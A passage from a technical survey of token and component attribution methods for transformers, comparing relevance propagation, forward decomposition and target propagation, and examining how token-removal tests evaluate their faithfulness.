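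To show that standard LRP can be unfaithful, Bakish and colleagues construct an ALiBi head whose query, key and value matrices are all zero, so its output depends only on the positions and a constant added to the values. Standard LRP gives every token a score of zero, while their method gives relevance to the positions. But zero is the correct score for the tokens' content, since replacing any token with another would leave the output unchanged. The example counts against standard LRP only if position is one of the things to be explained. It also leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the weights would add up to one, and because all the values are the same constant, the output would not depend on position either.

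The final scores also need not conserve relevance. Bakish and colleagues score each token by summing only the positive relevance entries across its embedding and the positional terms of all layers. A token with entries of 5 and −4 would score 5 instead of 1. As a result, no token can receive a negative score, and the total need not equal the logit. The method does better than AttnLRP in most of their token-removal tests, but its scores can only rank tokens by how strongly they support an output and cannot identify a token that counts against it, as $x_2$ does in the small network.

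## How decomposition methods carry contributions forward

LRP starts from an output and works back to its sources. Forward decomposition starts from the sources. It writes each hidden vector as a sum of parts, one for each source, and pushes every part through the layers until the logit itself comes out as a sum of labelled amounts. The sources can be input tokens, attention heads, neurons or anything else that divides a hidden vector into pieces. The vector at position $i$ is

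$$x_i=\sum_m x_{i\leftarrow m},$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow m}$ is the part that came from source $m$. To trace tokens, a method assigns each embedding wholly to its own token and sets all the other parts to zero. To trace the heads of one layer, it starts at that layer, with one part for each head's output and one for everything else in the residual stream.

### One block, step by step

Suppose a model reads two tokens, A and B, with vectors (8, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). At B's position, an attention head gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, let the values equal the vectors themselves and skip the normalisation before the attention. The head's output is

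$$0.75\,(8,0)+0.25\,(0.8,0.8)=(6,0)+(0.2,0.2).$$

The residual connection then adds B's own vector back, so the stream holds (7, 1), of which (6, 0) came from A and (1, 1) from B. This split is exact because a head with fixed attention weights is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. In later layers, each position holds parts from several tokens, so the method applies the head to each part separately and adds up the results that have the same label.

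Next, RMSNorm divides (7, 1) by its root mean square, which is 5. Dividing both parts by that same number gives (1.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), which add up to the correct result, (1.4, 0.2). LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean can also be done on each part separately.

The MLP's first matrix is linear, so the method can apply it to each source's contribution separately. The activation function is nonlinear. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1)$ is 1, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)$ is 2. The method therefore needs a rule for dividing each neuron's activation among the sources. The MLP's second matrix and the final residual addition are linear again. Biases belong to no source, so they need a separate rule.

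The parts always add up to the model's real vectors, but a part need not match the effect of removing its source. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the divisor of 5 come from a run with both tokens present. Without A, B would attend only to itself, and its vector would be (1.6, 1.6) before normalisation and (1, 1) after. That is five times the (0.2, 0.2) that the decomposition assigns to B. The value (0.2, 0.2) is correct only for an intervention that removes A's part while keeping the attention weights and the divisor fixed.

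### Reducing each layer to shares

A method can avoid carrying full vectors by reducing each layer to a table of shares. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, do this with a method called ALTI. They write an attention block's output $y$ as an exact sum of vectors $T_j$, one for each position $j$, and score each vector by how close it lies to the total:

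$$c_j=\frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|y-T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|y-T_k\|_1)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Multiplying the tables of successive layers then gives each input token's share of a later vector.

This step discards the direction of each contribution. If $T_1=(4,0)$ and $T_2=(-1,1)$, their sum is $(3,1)$, and the formula gives the first position a share of 1 and the second a share of 0. But if the next layer uses only the second entry of the sum, its input comes entirely from the second position. ALTI also leaves out the MLPs and the output layer, and its shares cannot be negative. It still outperformed gradient methods when Ferrando and colleagues removed words from the inputs of three BERT-like models, most clearly on long reviews.

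*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a method for language models that ties the scores to a particular prediction. Its first step is exact. The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and every block's output, so the logit is a sum of one amount per block, and each attention block's amount splits further among the positions it attended to. ALTI's shares then trace those positions back to input tokens. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$. As Arras and colleagues point out, the method doesn't trace the MLPs' amounts back to input tokens, so a word that acts through an MLP at the final position gets no credit for that effect.

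*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses closeness shares to draw a graph, working back from the prediction and keeping only the connections with large enough shares. Unlike activation patching, the method needs no second prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, reports the drawback that the method tends to pick out more generic components and larger circuits (subgraphs said to produce a behaviour). This may be because closeness to a hidden vector measures how much a component contributed to that vector, regardless of how the vector affects the answer.

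### Keeping the vectors and splitting the activations

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries the full vectors all the way to the output, including through the MLPs. If a neuron's input is $z$ and its activation is $f(z)$, the method multiplies every part of $z$ by the same slope, $f(z)/z$, so the results add up to $f(z)$. It also divides biases among the sources, in proportion to the absolute size of each source's dot product with the bias vector.

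One test of the scores on BERT classifiers replaced the highest-scoring words with the mask token that BERT saw in training. On film reviews, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. Even a simplified version of the method, without MLPs or biases, did better than an older method that reduced the contributions in every layer to shares, which suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping the vectors.

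The common slope has a weakness when large parts nearly cancel. If a ReLU neuron receives 10 from one token and −9.9 from another, its activation is only 0.1, but the rule passes on parts of 10 and −9.9. Contextual decomposition is an alternative that Murdoch, Liu and Yu developed for LSTMs in 2018 and others later adapted to transformers. It keeps just two parts, the source under study and everything else. In its original form, it splits an activation by averaging each part's effect over the orders in which the parts can be added. In this example, the first token contributes 10 if added first and 0.1 if added second, so it gets the average, 5.05, and the other token gets −4.95.

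Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, use a softmax instead. The name is short for "decomposed forward pass". If source $m$ contributes $z_m$ to a neuron's input, it receives the fraction

$$\alpha_m=\frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{z_{m'}}}$$

of the neuron's activation. No part can then exceed the activation itself, so the 10 and −9.9 become roughly 0.1 and 0.

These rules give different answers for the small ReLU network of the previous section, with $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ and an output of 5:

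| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Common slope (DecompX) | 6 | −1 |
| Average over orders (contextual decomposition) | 5 | 0 |
| Softmax (DePass) | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| *Actual change on removal* | 4 | −1 |

The softmax comes close for $x_1$ but gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong, as the γ-rule does at large $\gamma$.

The softmax also gives a share to a source that contributes nothing to a neuron, because $e^0=1$. With contributions of 2, −1 and 0, the third source receives 11% of the activation. As written, the formula would even credit tokens that come later in the text, whose contributions are zero, unless the software leaves them out. The scores also depend on how finely one divides the input. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", Hong and colleagues report scores of 6.16 and 1.27 for the two pieces of "Catalonia", or 7.43 in total, but 6.38 when they treat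 the word as one source from the start. Under the common slope, the total for the pieces would equal the score for the whole word if biases are left out.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic and defend it by experiment. On factual prompts, masking the top-scoring 10% of tokens cut the probability of Llama-2-7B's answer by 80.8% with the softmax and by 59.4% with a proportional split. This is good evidence that the softmax ranks supporting tokens better, at least on short prompts. It provides little evidence about tokens that count against an answer, which are the ones the rule gets wrong in the small network.

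### What is exact and what it costs

The methods in the table hold attention weights fixed, though contextual decomposition sometimes does not. None of the exact sums accounts for how a source changed those weights.

| Method | Exact | Approximated or left out | Passes and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | Sum of vectors in each attention block | Reduction to shares; MLPs and output layer left out | One forward pass; one table of token pairs per layer |
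| ALTI-Logit | Logit as a sum over blocks and attended positions | Tracing positions to tokens; MLP amounts not traced | Two forward passes; the same tables |
| Information flow routes | Sum of the vectors that enter each update | Reduction to shares; small connections dropped | One forward pass; a graph per prediction |
| DecompX | Sum of all parts, biases included | Split of activations and biases | One enlarged forward pass; a vector for every source at every position |
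| Contextual decomposition | Sum of the two parts | Split of activations | One pass per source; two vectors at every position |
| DePass | Sum of all parts | Split of activations | One enlarged pass, or several if memory runs short |

Memory is the main limit on keeping vectors. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 4,096 entries per vector, one layer's hidden state takes about 8 megabytes at two bytes per entry. Dividing it among the 1,000 source tokens takes about 8 gigabytes. Dividing it among neurons takes even more, since a single MLP layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of them. DePass must therefore process neurons in groups, but it still scored that layer in 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for ablating the neurons one at a time.

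### When forward and backward methods agree

Once the attention weights, divisors and slopes are fixed numbers, the whole model becomes a chain of matrices. Call their product $M$. If $x$ is a source's starting vector and $u$ is the direction that the output matrix reads for the chosen token, the source's contribution to the logit is

$$u\cdot(Mx)=(M^{\top}u)\cdot x.$$

Forward and backward methods give identical answers. A forward method computes $Mx$ for each source, then compares each result with $u$, while a backward method computes $M^{\top}u$ once and compares it with every source.

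DecompX and CP-LRP both treat attention weights, normalisation divisors and the ratio of each activation to its input as constants. They must therefore give the same token scores in a model without biases, as they do in the small network. They differ in how they handle biases. When neuron $h_1$ has a bias of 1, CP-LRP leaves the bias's share of 2 assigned to the bias, while DecompX divides it between the inputs, which end up with about 7.3 and −0.3.

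DePass has no such equivalent backward pass. Its softmax compares all the sources at each neuron, so what happens to one part depends on how the user has labelled the others. No fixed matrix can represent this dependence, and neither can an ordinary LRP pass, which does not use the labels.

Forward and backward methods also differ in how they handle queries and keys. An attention logit multiplies a query by a key, so if each is a sum of $M$ parts, the logit is a sum of $M^2$ products. With 1,000 source tokens, that is a million products for every pair of positions. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason DePass leaves the attention weights unexplained. AttnLRP doesn't need to track pairs of sources, so it can send relevance through queries and keys in the same backward pass as everything else.

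Whether a backward pass or an enlarged forward pass takes less computation depends on the question. A backward pass scores every source for one output, while an enlarged forward pass scores its chosen sources for every output, including directions inside the model. Hong and colleagues used the forward approach to measure how words contributed to a feature for climate change in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into more interpretable pieces. At the word "environmental", the feature's activation was 7.5. The earlier word "climate" contributed 9.4 to this total, and "environmental" itself contributed −0.7.

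They also tested such internal scores by intervention. They gave models false statements along with factual questions, trained a simple classifier to detect untruthful hidden states, and masked the tokens that contributed most to its output. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 10.2% to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% when they masked the tokens that the classifier itself had flagged. On multiple-choice questions, however, two Qwen2 models did better with the second, simpler method.

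### Propagating the target instead

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reverses the forward decomposition. It starts with $u$, the direction that raises the chosen token's logit, and carries it back through the layers. At each position and layer, this gives an "effective target", the direction in which a change to the residual stream would raise the logit in the linearised model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at that point. LTP scores every token, head and neuron with one forward pass and one backward pass.

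LTP also sends the target through the paths that forward methods leave out. In attention, it gives the value, query and key paths weights that add up to one, by default one half for the values and one quarter each for the queries and keys. In a gated MLP, the weights for the gate and the other branch also add up to one, and each is one half by default.

AttnLRP's half-rule produces exactly these shares. LTP also takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP, holds the normalisation divisor fixed, and replaces the gate's slope with the ratio of output to input. It gives the same scores as AttnLRP on the attention head from the previous section. The default version of LTP therefore seems to be AttnLRP in different terms. Jantsch and colleagues did not use either version of LRP as a baseline, so their results are best read as a test of these shared rules against other kinds of method.

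One inherited property is that the scores do not add up to the logit, except in DePass, which loses nothing. Jantsch and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer to the softmax's bias term and call it small. But over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it would add up to about 73%, in line with the average gap of 0.73 they report between the tokens' total and the logit.

The test of token scores replaces embeddings with zeros and records the probability of the correct answer. "Disruption" removes the highest-scoring tokens, and "recovery" keeps only those. The table gives the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher is better. The tasks are factual completions, questions about a passage, and film reviews.

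| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Best attention score | 19.6 | 72.4 | 11.9 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP's lead over plain attention was small when the answer was in one span of a passage and large when the evidence was spread over a review. DePass did worse than chance on reviews, though nothing in its own tests on short prompts suggested it would. However, average attention beat LTP on reviews with Llama-2-7B (31.9 to 26.3), and DePass beat LTP on facts with Qwen3-4B (20.5 to 15.8). All these figures come from single runs.

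The component results are harder to interpret. Jantsch and colleagues ranked all heads and neurons, then restored them in order from the highest-ranked. On facts, LTP scored 123.5 with Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of 81.4 for attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching. A score above 100 means the partial model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the full model did. A method that ranks every supporting component first will score above 100, because the components that oppose the answer are still missing. Such a method is good at finding supporting components, but a subset that outperforms the model is not a faithful copy of it. With GPT-2 Large, attribution patching beat LTP on both component tasks, and its scores of 230.7 and 142.0 raise the same doubt about faithfulness.

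Jantsch and colleagues' direct comparison with activation patching is more informative. They patched each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 200 prompts where the task was to name the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other. LTP's scores correlated at 0.80 with the measured effects, and 14 of its top 20 heads were also in patching's top 20. The signs agreed for every head with a real effect. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

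Speed is LTP's clearest advantage over forward decomposition. LTP took 129 seconds on the passage task, while DePass and activation patching each took about an hour and a half. Peak memory was similar for all three.

Conservation allows any weights that add up to one, so how to weight the paths remains an open choice. Jantsch and colleagues varied $p$, the weight on the values and the ungated MLP branch, with the remaining $1-p$ going to queries, keys and gates. At $p=1$ the method reduces to CP-LRP's rules, so the experiment also compares the two versions of LRP. For tokens in film reviews, the total was 38.3 at the default of $p=0.5$, 27.4 at $p=1$ and 6.5 at $p=0$. For components in the recipient task, it was 87.7 at the default and 30.0 at $p=1$, but peaked at 113.5 at $p=0.3$. When they varied only the MLP weights, sending 90% through the gate raised the component score to 153.4. Equal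 shares did much better than ignoring queries, keys and gates, but the best weights for ranking tokens were not the best for ranking components.

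## Testing token scores by removing tokens

Versions of LRP and forward decomposition often score the same tokens differently, and researchers usually compare them by experiment. Removing a token that supports an answer should lower the answer's logit, while removing an irrelevant token should change it very little. This experiment began in image classification, where it was called "pixel flipping". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes it as a loop that removes input features from the most to the least relevant and records the network's output after each removal.

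### Perturbation curves

For a language model, the experimenter first ranks the tokens of a prompt by their scores. They replace the top token with something neutral, such as a vector of zeros, run the model again and record the logit. Then they replace the second token as well, and so on until no original tokens are left. The recorded logits form the most-relevant-first curve, which should drop quickly if the ranking is good. A second series of runs starts from the bottom of the ranking. It gives the least-relevant-first curve, which should stay high for as long as possible. The result of the test is the area between the two curves,

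$$\Delta A=A_{\text{least first}}-A_{\text{most first}},$$

where each $A$ is the average logit along a curve.

Suppose that a logit of 6 is the sum of contributions from three tokens: 6 from A, 2 from B and −2 from C. A method that ranks them in that order produces these curves:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (A, B, C) | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
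| Least relevant first (C, B, A) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The area between the curves is 4. A method that mistakenly ranks B above A gets averages of 2 and 4, so it scores only 2. A random ranking scores zero on average, because every order is as likely as its reverse.

Some researchers start from an empty prompt and add the tokens back. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this gives no new information if both tests use the same replacement for missing tokens. Adding tokens from least to most relevant produces the same inputs as removing them from most to least relevant, in the opposite order.

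### AttnLRP's results in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues used this test to compare AttnLRP with earlier methods on Llama 2-7B, replacing each removed token's embedding with zeros. They took 4,000 texts each from IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia. For the reviews, they trained a final linear layer on top of the frozen model to classify them as positive or negative, and it reached 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia, the model predicted the next word after 512 tokens of an article. Attention rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers.

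| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |

The standard errors were at most 0.05 for IMDB and 0.15 for Wikipedia, so noise does not explain AttnLRP's lead. But CP-LRP did worse than gradient-weighted attention on Wikipedia, so rule-based relevance propagation does not guarantee a better ranking than a well-chosen attention-based method.

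AttnLRP differs from CP-LRP in two ways on this model, and Achtibat and colleagues tested them separately. Sending relevance through the attention weights raised the IMDB score from 1.72 to 2.09, and using the half-rule in the gated MLPs raised it further to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the same two steps raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. About half of AttnLRP's advantage therefore came from the half-rule.

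On ViT-B-16, an image transformer, the attention rules made little difference. Over 3,200 images, AttnLRP's curves had average heights of 7.67 and 1.48, for a score of 6.19. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with its original ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule in most linear layers. The γ-rule therefore accounts for 3.53 of the 3.66 points between the original CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Two larger image transformers showed the same pattern. Achtibat and colleagues chose the γ values with this kind of test, so the comparison favours both LRP versions over untuned methods, though they also tuned several of the competing methods.

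### Sentences with known evidence

Another way to check token scores, without removing any tokens, is to use a task where people know which token should matter. In "The paintings in the old museum are", the verb is plural because "paintings" is plural, and "museum" is irrelevant. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 such sentences from real text and used a grammar parser to mark each verb's subject. They explained the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, and counted only the sentences where the model preferred the correct form.

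The comparison covered five methods on six models. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The "Gradient" method uses only the size of the slope. ALTI-Logit has no entries for BERT because it would need a substantial redesign for that architecture.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
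|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on the Llama models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Gated MLPs, which only the Llama models have, may contribute, but they cannot fully explain it, because AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gated MLPs.

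Two other measures, based on the rank of the subject and its share of the positive relevance, gave broadly similar results. But on a fourth measure, which required positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance on every other token, all three decomposition methods did worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues reasonably blame the measure. In a sentence that begins "These paintings", the word "these" is also evidence for a plural verb, so a faithful method may well give it positive relevance.

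The labels can also be wrong. In an earlier benchmark of this kind, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small, based on the subject's rank, was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the new one.

Even perfect labels would describe English grammar rather than the model. A model could pick the correct verb form by relying on some other plural word, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by human labels applies here. AttnLRP's 88% on Llama is good evidence that the method usually finds the main token behind the choice, but much weaker evidence about its scores for the other tokens.

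### Newer comparisons

The two LRP versions performed similarly in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), where Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied them to 60 failures by Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and tool use. For each failure, they scored each prompt token by its contribution to the model's preference for a wrong token over a better one. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient.

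In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma anyway. The gradient gave high scores mainly to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP versions gave them to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues conclude that either version would work for diagnosing failures. But their test has no random baseline, and masking part of a prompt can stop the model from producing a wrong token without leading it to the right one.

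*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies the perturbation test outside language, to transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Cell2Sentence represents each cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most active, and builds on an existing language model, here Pythia or Gemma2. scGPT combines each gene's name with its measured activity. A linear classifier on top predicts the cell type, and the attribution methods score the genes. The table gives the area between the curves.

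| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

LRP ranked first on all three models, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same test to choose both the method and the LRP rules for each model. Reporting the score of the better of two sets of rules makes LRP look slightly better than it is. This doesn't change the main result, because even the worse set beat every other method on every model, although integrated gradients came within about 3% of it on Pythia. The choice of rules is less certain, because the two sets differ by 4% to 15%, the winner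 changes between models, and no separate test confirms the choice. On Gemma2, the winning rules mixed the two versions of LRP by holding attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, but keeping the half-rule.

They also compared the scores with biological knowledge. Ranking genes by relevance recovered the known marker genes of each cell type far better than ranking them by activity. For subtypes of blood cells, the agreement was weaker when the model's prediction was wrong. This comparison supports the scores in the same way as the grammar benchmark and has the same limitation, since a model can classify cells correctly using genes that biologists don't list as markers.

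New methods also tend to do well in tests run by their inventors. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its approach won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) finds its own method the most faithful. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff complain that such studies usually run only one version of the test, although another might rank the methods differently.

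### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of replacement

A prompt in which half the embeddings are zeros is unlike anything a language model saw in training, so the logit may fall because the input is strange, not because it has lost important information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the "most fatal flaws" of pixel flipping. Tests on internal components face the same problem. In an image classification example from the 2020 review, the curve for integrated gradients was by far the steepest at first, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that happen to fool a network, and notes that LRP did not run into them. A method can therefore produce a steep curve by finding the model's weak spots.

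Researchers also remove tokens in different ways. Achtibat and colleagues replace them with zeros, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, replaces words with padding tokens and blurs the removed parts of images. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged but prevents every position from attending to the removed token.

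These are different interventions, and they can have different effects even in a single attention head. Take the earlier example of a head with attention logits of $\ln 3$ and 0, values of 4 and −4, and an output of 2. "Removing" the first token could mean any of the following:

| Intervention on the first token | New attention weights | New output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero, keep the weights | 0.75 and 0.25 | −1 | 3 |
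| Set its embedding to zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| Block attention to it | 0 and 1 | −4 | 6 |

The second row assumes a head without biases, as in Llama 2, so a zero embedding gives a zero key and a zero value in the first layer. The token's attention logit is then 0, but softmax still gives it positive weight. The "removed" token therefore receives half the head's attention and contributes nothing to the output.

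Blücher and colleagues show that such choices can reverse a ranking. They compared integrated gradients, LRP and plain gradients on image classifiers. When they removed the most relevant patches first and filled the gaps with pieces of random training images, integrated gradients ranked first. When they used a diffusion model to fill the gaps with plausible content instead, LRP ranked first and integrated gradients last. When they removed the least relevant patches first, integrated gradients ranked last with the training images and first with the diffusion model.

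Blücher and colleagues address this by combining both orders into a single score, symmetric relevance gain. It equals the area between the two curves, the measure Achtibat and colleagues adopted. In the example with tokens A, B and C, suppose that each replacement also lowers the logit by 1, whichever token it replaces, because the prompt looks odd. The curves become 6, −1, −4, −3 and 6, 7, 4, −3. Their averages fall from 1 and 5 to −0.5 and 3.5, but the difference between them, which is the combined score, is still 4. Blücher and colleagues tried 40 ways of removing image patches and found that the combined score ranked the methods consistently.

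The subtraction works only for damage that doesn't depend on which token is missing. The start-of-text token may be an exception in language models, because many heads attend to it heavily and removing it could disrupt them all. A method that ranks this token highly would then score well because of the disruption. Rankings that stay consistent across different ways of removing patches could also be wrong, since all of those ways could share the same bias.

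Training a model on incomplete inputs addresses the problem more directly. Blücher and colleagues tested two image networks with the same architecture but different training. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognised pictures with most patches replaced by a plain colour, while the other did not. Whether an input is unfamiliar therefore depends on the model's training, not on how odd the input looks to a person. But training on incomplete inputs takes a lot of computation, and retraining an existing model produces a new one, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

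Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by masking tokens from the start, which gives Steerling-8B a learned representation for "no information at this position". BERT was also trained with masks, so the DecompX results on film reviews are easier to trust than results from zeroed embeddings in Llama 2. For models trained only to predict the next token, the best available check is probably to repeat the test with several replacements for the removed tokens and see whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

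### Rankings without magnitudes

The perturbation test uses only the order of the scores. In the example, scores of 6, 2 and −2 give an area of 4, and so do scores of 100, 1 and 0.5, because the order is the same. The second set is wrong about every size and about the sign of C. Adding a constant to every score or doubling them all would not change the result. The test therefore cannot show whether LRP benefits from conservation, which concerns the sum of the scores. Because only the order matters, Bakish and colleagues' position-aware version of LRP can do well in token-removal tests without giving any token a negative score.

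Removing tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each, so the test is coarser still for long prompts. *Tracing the Evidence* sorts the tokens into at most 20 groups and removes one group at each step. In Tan and colleagues' study, prompts for the software-tool tasks average about 12,400 tokens. With 20 groups, each would hold about 620 tokens, and how tokens rank within a group would not affect the result.

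"Soft" tests remove more or less of each token's embedding according to the size of its score. The amount of information removed therefore differs between a method that gives many tokens high scores and one that gives only a few tokens high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise methods unfairly, and adjusts the results for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

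Blücher and colleagues describe a test called sensitivity-n, which compares magnitudes more directly. It removes a fixed number of features and checks whether their scores add up to the change in output. Removing A and B lowers the logit by 8, from 6 to −2. Their scores add up to 8 in the first set and 101 in the second.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made a related check on a second model, which predicts how the activity of 128 simulated genes changes when an experimenter alters one of them. When they removed the input that identifies the altered gene, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. LRP's scores for that input had an absolute rank correlation of 0.81 with the resulting changes in output. This is stronger evidence than a large area between two curves because it compares the scores with measured effects, though a rank correlation doesn't show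 that the sizes match. The corresponding check for individual tokens compares each score with the token's leave-one-out effect, as You and colleagues have done for LRP.

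## Why conserved relevance can still be wrong

Conservation fixes the total of the relevance scores but not how that total is divided among the inputs. For example, a network that multiplies its three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, outputs 24. Scores of (8, 8, 8), (6, 6, 12) and (24, 0, 0) all add up to 24, as do infinitely many others. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so each input has a leave-one-out effect of 24. These effects add up to 72, so no conserving method can reproduce them. A conserving method can at most match their proportions, by giving each input a score of 8. Achtibat and colleagues say that a faithful decomposition should approximate the original function as closely as possible, as well as conserve relevance.

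You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use this product to show that AttnLRP can get even the proportions wrong. The half-rule splits a product's relevance equally between two factors, and the network needs two steps to multiply three numbers:

| Order of multiplication | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
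| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| *Leave-one-out effect, either order* | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, the last multiplication assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, and that second 12 is then divided between the 2 and the 3. Changing the order of multiplication swaps the scores of 2 and 4, although the function and all its slopes stay the same. The distortion grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten numbers one after another, the last one gets half the relevance and the first two get 1/512 each, even though setting any of the ten to zero makes the output zero.

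AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues supported this objection to LRP with a ReLU example, and You and colleagues extend it to the products central to attention. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so with a baseline of zero it assigns 8 to each input in either order.

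### The same attention computed in two orders

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so each term in a head's output is a query entry times a key entry times a value entry. Software can compute the output as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. Under the half-rule, the first order gives half of each term's relevance to the value and a quarter each to the query and key. The second gives half to the query and a quarter each to the key and value.

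You et al. built one small network of each kind, with the same weights, to recognise handwritten digits in 14 by 14 pixel images. The networks were right 85% of the time. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The correlation between these scores and the effect of setting single pixels to zero was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Since both figures are close to zero, the order of multiplication cannot be the main reason for the poor match.

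Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so an invariant explanation can evidently still be misleading. The signs may be unreliable, however, because You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to one, and dividing by a negative sum would have reversed every sign in the set.

### Leave-one-out tests on BERT

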